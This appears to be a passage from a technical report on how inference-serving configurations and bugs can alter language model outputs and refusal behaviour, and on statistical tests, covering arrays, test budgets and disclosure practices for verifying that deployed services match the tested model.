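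### With text alone

A tester who has neither probabilities nor weights has to collect many answers from two services and compare them statistically. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind for any pair of services, or for one service at two different times.

The tester sends the same prompts to the reference service and the host several times at temperature 1. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where the characters or tokens match. Suppose two answers from the reference match in 12 positions on average, two from the host in 14, and one from each in 10. The distance between the services is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both ran the same model correctly, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To judge whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle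 the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the distance is at least 6.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds so that it can later recognize its own text.) The test was much worse at distinguishing fp16 from fp32, which is partly an advantage when looking for bugs because that difference is mostly rounding.

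Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. A service failed only if it differed from both the fp32 and the fp16 version in at least five of ten repetitions. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four from Perplexity. One of these was about as far from the original Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Every service from Together AI passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the researchers say they did not share the results with it before publication.

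The choice of prompts affected the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B on Fireworks passed when continuing Wikipedia texts but failed on programming tasks and conversations. A failure also doesn't show whether the cause is quantization, a watermark, a different default setting or a bug. The answers were only 50 to 250 tokens long, so the test would have missed faults that appear only in longer answers. It can also detect only faults that affect many requests, because a bug in 0.8% of them would affect about two of 250 answers.

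Researchers later used the test on closed models and harmful prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The prompts included JailbreakBench and a similar collection, AdvBench. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official versions. According to the study, passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

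Gao's method needs too many requests to be used for constant monitoring. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the number by searching for "border inputs", on which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only text. The researchers tried it on 131 services from 34 providers. Because it is so sensitive, it could also react to a harmless change of kernel, so an alarm is a reason to run a more specific test.

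Unlike a bug, a host that wants to deceive its customers could recognize published test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Such a host could pass any test with known prompts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a check based on single-token answers, considers this possibility. A tester who cannot trust the host should keep the prompts private and make them look like ordinary traffic.

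### Moonshot's checks of hosting companies

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, created a test for companies that host them. Moonshot AI explains in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that quality varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check it. The test focuses on tool calls, which are requests by the model for another program to do something, such as search the web. According to EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service.

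The main score, F1, combines precision P (how many of the host's tool calls match one on the official service) and recall R (how many of the official calls the host also makes):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The test also checks whether each call has a valid format. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some hosts reached a similarity of only 61% to 72%.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports what happened when an engineer ran the test on vLLM. Of 4,000 requests, 1,286 led to a valid tool call on Moonshot's service but only 218 on vLLM. The prompts lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and vLLM had turned empty messages into a form that Kimi's chat template could not read. The code that extracts tool calls from the text also rejected slightly unusual names. After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 and F1 to 83.57%.

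All three faults were in how the software built the prompt or read the answer, so they would have appeared at any batch size and on any chip. More than 300 calls still had errors after the repairs, partly because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can choose. A host without this restriction can therefore score lower than the official service even if it calculates every logit correctly.

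A broader version came out with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks. The first tests whether the host enforces the right sampling settings, since wrong settings had caused many of the earlier complaints. Others cover images, tool calls and programming. The check most relevant to configuration-dependent bugs generates 32 answers to each competition mathematics problem, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. Moonshot chose it to expose faults in the key-value cache and losses from quantization that short benchmarks miss. All six checks together take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

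Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and plans to publish each host's results, which gives hosts a reason to fix faults before customers notice. Moonshot sells the service it uses as the standard, so it benefits when other hosts look worse. None of the six checks measures refusals, so a host could pass all of them with a model that refuses less often than the official one.

### How much difference to tolerate

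Each of these tests needs a tolerance, unless the two runs should match bit for bit. If the tolerance is too narrow, harmless rounding differences trigger alarms, and if it is too wide, real faults pass. A tester who checked 31 healthy services every day, with a false alarm rate of 1% per check, would get a false alarm about every three days, and after a few weeks people may stop investigating the alarms.

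Choosing a threshold for Ekka looks easy because of the wide gap between 1.41 and 3.13. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 did not reduce its success on nine bugs. But Gu and colleagues took their cases from public trackers, which a bug with a ratio of 1.3 would probably never have reached. Ekka would miss such a bug at any of the thresholds they tried.

A tester who accepts several kinds of hardware has to allow a wider tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues set the limit for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using both A100 and H200 chips. Harmless differences between the two chips made it hard to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Detection was much better when the host and tester both used H200s. Setting a separate limit for each type of chip keeps the test sensitive, but the tester must know which chip handled the request.

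How firmly a model normally refuses a prompt can help testers tell rounding differences from bugs. Rounding alone can flip the model's decision on a borderline prompt, so a tester would need many flips, mostly in one direction, to suspect a fault. If the model normally refuses a request by a wide margin, even one flip at temperature 0 justifies a closer look at the logits.

### When both sides share a fault

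A comparison cannot detect a fault that both sides share. The Gemma 2 fault, for example, was in the transformers library, which engineers often treat as correct and which Gu and colleagues used as a reference. An engine that copied the faulty code would have matched it perfectly. Ekka's full-precision run would not have helped, because it uses the same code with more digits, so the ratio would have stayed close to 1.

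Two engines may also both read the chat template that comes with the model, and if that file is faulty, both will build the same wrong prompt. For Kimi K2, the developers had to repair the template as well as vLLM.

A simple reference implementation avoids many serving bugs because it leaves out the optimizations that cause them. It can still contain errors that come from misunderstanding the model's design. An independently written second implementation is more useful for catching those errors, as it was for Gemma 2.

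Testers can check an implementation against known answers without needing another implementation. An engineer can work out a small normalization by hand, and an evaluator can compare a benchmark score with the one the developer published. Refusals are harder to check this way because developers often keep their harmful test prompts private. An outsider may find that two servers refuse equally often and still not know whether either matches the model the developer tested.

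## How much of the range of settings a safety test can cover

Comparing two servers covers only the configurations those servers use, and a large service may use hundreds. Take an illustrative service with three types of chip, four classes of batch size, four classes of sequence length, two precisions and three ways of splitting the model across chips. Its servers may or may not reuse cached text. They may also use *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The number of configurations is

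3 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,152

A safety suite of 5,000 prompts would need 5.76 million answers to cover every configuration, and the next software release could make those results out of date.

### All pairs in 16 runs

Many bugs need only one or two particular settings to appear, such as a certain chip together with a large batch. Testing every combination of two settings takes far fewer than 1,152 runs, because one run with seven settings covers 21 pairs (chip with batch class, chip with precision and so on) and the service has only 169 different pairs. A *covering array* is a short list of test configurations in which every combination of any t settings occurs at least once. For pairs, t is 2.

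The four batch classes and four length classes alone form 16 pairs, and each run covers only one, so the list needs at least 16 runs. Sixteen runs are also enough, and the table shows which chip (A, B or C) each one uses.

| Batch size | Up to 1,000 tokens | 1,001 to 8,000 | 8,001 to 32,000 | 32,001 to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | A | B | C | A |
| 9 to 32 | B | A | A | C |
| 33 to 128 | C | A | A | B |
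| 129 to 256 | A | C | B | A |

Every chip appears in every row and every column, so the runs pair each chip with every batch class and every length class. The tester can spread the other four settings over the same 16 runs and still cover every pair. If chip B gives wrong results for batches of 33 to 128, one of the runs will trigger the fault.

But each cell has only one chip, so the 16 runs cover at most 16 of the 48 combinations of chip, batch class and length class. They would miss a fault that occurs only with chip B, a batch of 33 to 128 and a prompt under 1,000 tokens. Covering all triples (t = 3) takes at least 48 runs, and 64 are enough.

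Some combinations of settings are impossible, for example because a chip doesn't support a number format. If a server can't start with one of the planned configurations, the tester loses all 21 of that configuration's pairs. The tester therefore has to exclude impossible combinations before generating the list of configurations, which can make the list longer.

A covering array ensures only that the faulty code runs. That is enough to find a crash, but a silent error can go unnoticed unless the tester compares the output with a reference.

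### How many settings a fault needs

Whether pairs or triples are enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to trigger a typical fault. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo at NIST used failure reports from several kinds of software to count the conditions behind each failure, including input values as well as settings. The table gives the cumulative share of failures.

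| Conditions needed | Medical devices | NASA database | Web server | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 68% | 42% | 29% |
| At most 2 | 97% | 93% | 70% | 76% |
| At most 3 | 99% | 98% | 89% | 95% |
| At most 4 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |

None of these failures needed more than six conditions to occur. If serving software followed the same pattern, testing every pair of settings would trigger 70% to 97% of the faults.

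Engines may show a similar pattern, because an engine usually selects a kernel by checking a few conditions, and a fault in that kernel should depend only on those conditions. The 17 errors that Gu and colleagues reproduced also seem to depend on few settings. According to the errors' short descriptions, four involve a split across several chips and three involve a quantized format. For a company that serves a single model, one wrong setting may have been enough to trigger these errors.

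However, that sample favours simple bugs, because the researchers left out errors that were hard to reproduce. The SGLang crash that Zhao and colleagues triggered needed four conditions and a sequence of 53 events. A covering array of fixed settings doesn't include the order of events or the server's earlier activity. The NIST figures are also more than twenty years old and come from programs that did not choose between hundreds of kernels on specialized chips. They justify starting with pairs and adding triples for chip, batch and length, but they don't show that testing all triples would find at least 89% of the bugs in an inference engine.

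### Bugs inside a class that passed

The four batch classes group 256 batch sizes, and the four length classes group 128,000 lengths. If each size and length is counted separately, the service has about 2.4 billion configurations, even if all the requests in a batch have the same length. The covering array uses one member of each class to represent the rest.

Suppose a kernel fails only when the batch contains 48 requests, and the tester uses a batch of 64 to represent the class of sizes from 33 to 128. The test passes, and the tester records the whole class as safe. A test at a random size from the class would have a 1 in 96 chance of finding the fault. If the tester chose each size independently at random, it would take 67 tests to have a better than even chance of finding it.

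Anthropic did not publish the batch sizes at which approximate top-k failed, so outsiders can't tell whether a test with four batch classes would have caught the failure.

Classes of settings work better when their boundaries match those in the software. For example, if an engine has recorded graphs for batches of 8 and 16 and switches to another kernel above 16, engineers can read these limits in the code and group batch sizes 9 to 16 together, since they all use the same recording and probably the same kernels. Compiler bugs may not follow any limit visible in the code, so for tests that need little compute, it is safer to try all 256 batch sizes.

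### A plan with a budget

A tester can spend most of the configurations on cheap checks and most of the prompts on a few important configurations. This is one possible budget for the illustrative service:

| Test | Configurations | Texts or prompts for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical check of every combination of classes | 1,152 | 20 | 23,040 |
| Numerical check of every batch size | 1,536 | 5 | 7,680 |
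| Safety screen | 64 | 250 | 16,000 |
| Full safety suite | 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| All tests | | | 86,720 |

The total is about 1.5% of the 5.76 million answers needed to run the full suite in every configuration. Batch size and input length can vary while the server runs, so the tester doesn't have to restart it for each configuration. The remaining settings require starting the server at most 72 times. If each start takes 20 minutes, that is up to 24 hours on one set of machines.

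The numerical check compares logits with those of a reference implementation, so it needs no grader. The second row covers all 256 batch sizes on three chips in two precisions, which makes 1,536 configurations. Comparing logits does not detect faults in sampling, so the engineer should also run the sampling code on a list of known probabilities and count how often it returns each token.

The safety screen uses the 64 configurations of the covering array for triples. It includes 200 borderline prompts, where small disturbances can change the model's response, and 50 requests that the model normally refuses by a wide margin. When Kadadekar repeated Study A with a subset enriched with sensitive prompts, the scorer's safety labels changed in 1.68% of cases instead of 0.51%.

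Some new benchmarks focus on such borderline cases. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The developers say that models answer in most cases, even when they recognize that a question could have a harmful use. The questions are not public, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents most testers from using them.

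With 64 configurations, a false alarm rate of 5% for each would produce about three false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the tester can require that a configuration's result have less than a 0.08% probability of occurring by chance before raising the alarm. If all the flips on borderline prompts are from refusal to compliance, 11 flips are then needed to raise the alarm, so the screen can miss a bug that affects fewer than 5.5% of these prompts. Among the 50 firm refusals, a single flip is enough to raise the alarm.

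The full suite provides the tightest bound. By the rule of three, 5,000 prompts without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 0.06% in the configuration tested, but this bound does not apply to the other 1,144 configurations.

The plan should change as results come in. If a configuration fails the numerical check, the tester should find the cause and then run the safety screen on that configuration, even if it was not among the 64. Kadadekar similarly recommends escalating only when outputs become unstable or refusals flip. When resources are limited, Kadadekar would test quantization first, then batching, then the effect of the particular requests that share a batch.

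### Traffic and possible harm

The operator could run the full suite on the eight most used configurations, which it can identify from its traffic logs. A fault in a configuration that handles 40% of requests would harm many people before anyone noticed.

Traffic is a poor guide to misuse, though. Suppose that long prompts on chip C make up 0.5% of all requests but 15% of those that the service's safety classifier flags. Testers who ranked configurations by total traffic would never fully test this one, although it might come near the top in a ranking by flagged requests.

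People who want harmful answers can also influence the configuration. Anyone can send a long prompt, and a determined user can repeat a request until it reaches a faulty server. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of reaching one, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts does so is 98%.

Long sessions deserve particular attention because models can do more in them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a report on the tests and safeguards of the programming model GPT-5.2-Codex, attributes the model's record score on professional hacking challenges partly to compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary so the model can keep working. A test with short prompts would miss both this ability and any serving fault that appears only after hours of work.

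Ranking by harm also has a weakness, since it depends on guesses about where refusals might fail. A reasonable compromise would give five of the eight places to the most used configurations and the other three to those where a failure would do the most damage, such as long sessions in which the model can run commands.

### Changes that call for new tests

A test result applies to the software the server was running at the time. Kadadekar argues that operators should repeat the safety tests after any change to how the server computes answers. Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, and may be unnecessary because different changes create different risks.

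| Change | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routing or load balancing | Live tests through the router | The calculations stay the same, but requests may reach other servers |
| Compiler | Numerical check of all configurations on that chip, then the safety screen | The compiler can alter the code for any tensor shape |
| Kernel | Numerical check of all batch sizes and around length limits | The fault may affect only a few shapes |
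| Sampling code | Test with known probabilities on the production chip | Logits do not reveal this kind of fault |
| Precision of the weights or cache | Full safety suite | Refusal rates can shift without any bug |
| New chip type or new split | All tests that include the new setting | Old results do not cover it |
| Removal of a workaround | The test that first revealed the old fault, at all batch sizes | The workaround may be hiding another fault |

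The three Claude bugs of 2025 illustrate several of these rows. For example, the load balancing change of 29 August did not alter the model, so a company that reruns its tests only after changes to the model or its kernels would not have rerun them that day.

Several changes in one week also make results harder to interpret. In August 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect user reports to individual changes. Recording the software version with each test answer and releasing changes to separate groups of servers would both help.

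### Tests on live servers

Planned tests use configurations the operator knows about. Tests on live servers, which Anthropic promised after its 2025 bugs, can also reveal configurations that nobody intended. Test prompts pass through the real router and share batches with real requests, at both quiet and peak hours. Over time they reach many chips, including any defective ones. Privacy rules are less of an obstacle, because engineers may read the answers to their own test prompts.

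These tests are far more useful if the operator records which servers handled each prompt. Suppose a company sends 200 test prompts an hour, each as a new conversation. A routing error that affects 0.8% of requests would send about 38 of the 4,800 daily prompts to the wrong servers. If, as in the earlier example, the model normally fails on 2% of prompts and the error adds 10 percentage points, the company should expect 4.6 failures among those 38 prompts instead of 0.8. Across all 4,800 prompts, the expected number of failures rises only from 96 to about 100, with a standard deviation of nearly 10, so the increase would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

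Live tests reach each configuration in proportion to its share of traffic, so they cover rare configurations slowly. A configuration that handles 0.01% of requests would receive one test prompt about every two days, so operators still need planned tests for rare configurations. They also have to make sure that test prompts take the same route as other requests. If a special label exempts test prompts from filters or sends them to a quiet server, the results no longer apply to ordinary users.

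### Faults that are hard to reproduce

Even specialists such as Gu and colleagues cannot test some configurations. They considered 36 known errors for testing Ekka but left out 24 of them. They used the other 12, along with 5 newer errors.

| Reason for leaving the error out | Errors |
|---|---|
| It needed special hardware (Nvidia's Blackwell chips in five cases, AMD's GPUs in two) | 7 |
| The model was too large for the researchers' machines | 9 |
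| It involved engine features that Ekka did not support | 4 |
| It needed an old engine version or a very specific concurrency or length condition | 4 |

Testing for sixteen of the 24 errors mainly requires the right equipment. An operator that already runs large models on these chips could do it, but an evaluator with one rented GPU could not. The four errors in the last row are harder for everyone to test for, because adding machines is not enough to recreate a rare combination of events.

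The researchers also knew what to look for. A safety tester searching for unknown faults under the same constraints would probably reach an even smaller share.

### What outside evaluators can control

People who test a closed model through its API control little besides the prompt. They can choose a platform, which mattered for Claude in 2025, but not a particular server. The table compares the testers' options with the information the developer could log for them.

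| Setting | What an evaluator can do | What the developer could log with each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, software version, precision and split | Choose a platform, if there are several | A code that identifies the configuration |
| Batch size | Send many requests at once | The smallest and largest batch during the answer |
| Sequence length | Choose the length of the prompt | Whether the server processed the prompt in pieces |
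| Cache | Repeat the beginning of an earlier prompt | The number of tokens taken from the cache |
| Speculative decoding | Usually nothing | Whether it was on |

A server may spread simultaneous requests over several machines or handle them one after another, so sending many at once does not guarantee a large batch. Even Kadadekar, who controlled the server, usually could not confirm that requests had shared a batch.

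Developers who may not want to reveal their hardware or software to outsiders could still label each answer with an unexplained code for the configuration that produced it. If 992 of 1,000 test answers carry the code K7 and eight carry M2, the evaluator knows that M2 has hardly been tested. The developer could explain the codes to a regulator or an auditor. It could also let approved evaluators request a particular code, so that they could run the full safety suite on M2.

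Such logs are reliable only if the developer is honest and the software works correctly. In Anthropic's routing error, a log that recorded the server the router was supposed to choose might have shown no problem. The server that computes the answer should therefore write the log entry.

### Disclosure rules and practice

Official documents call for realistic and reproducible tests but give little detail about servers. In the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

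A test has external validity if its results also hold under real conditions. A developer that tests on a server unlike the one its customers use should therefore be able to explain why the difference does not matter. But this general requirement does not specify how similar the two servers must be, or whether a test must cover more than one configuration.

NIST published a first draft of its own voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The guidance covers automated benchmarks of language models and is meant to make their results more valid, transparent and reproducible. FedScoop reports that the NIST centre behind the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

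In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the draft and based three principles for designing tests on it: comparability, external validity and cost control. For external validity, the network asks evaluators to approximate real use as closely as practical. Its examples are prompt format, interaction style and task complexity, but not the server. The network also advises evaluators to record serving details, but they can record only what the provider discloses.

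System cards could report the hardware and serving settings used in safety tests, but the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum leaves them out. For tests by the outside security company Irregular, OpenAI gives the interface (the Responses API), the reasoning effort ("xhigh") and the limit of 1,000 turns per challenge, and mentions that automatic compaction was on. It does not give the chip, precision, batch size or engine version for these tests or for OpenAI's own refusal tests, so readers can't tell how closely the test servers matched the ones customers used.

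Configuration-dependent bugs matter for tests of dangerous abilities as well as tests of refusals. OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below its "High" level for cybersecurity because the model was not consistent enough. According to the system card, a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with that level. A serving bug can cause such mistakes, so if the test server had one and the production server did not, the model would seem less dangerous in testing than it was in production. There is no sign that this happened, but the published details don't rule it out.

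Reports on other evaluations are often incomplete too. EvalEval, a project that collects published test results and examines their documentation, finds that the test setup is fully documented for only about 3% of scores. It asks developers to disclose prompts, sampling settings, random seeds, code and the version of the testing software, but not the chip, batch size or precision.
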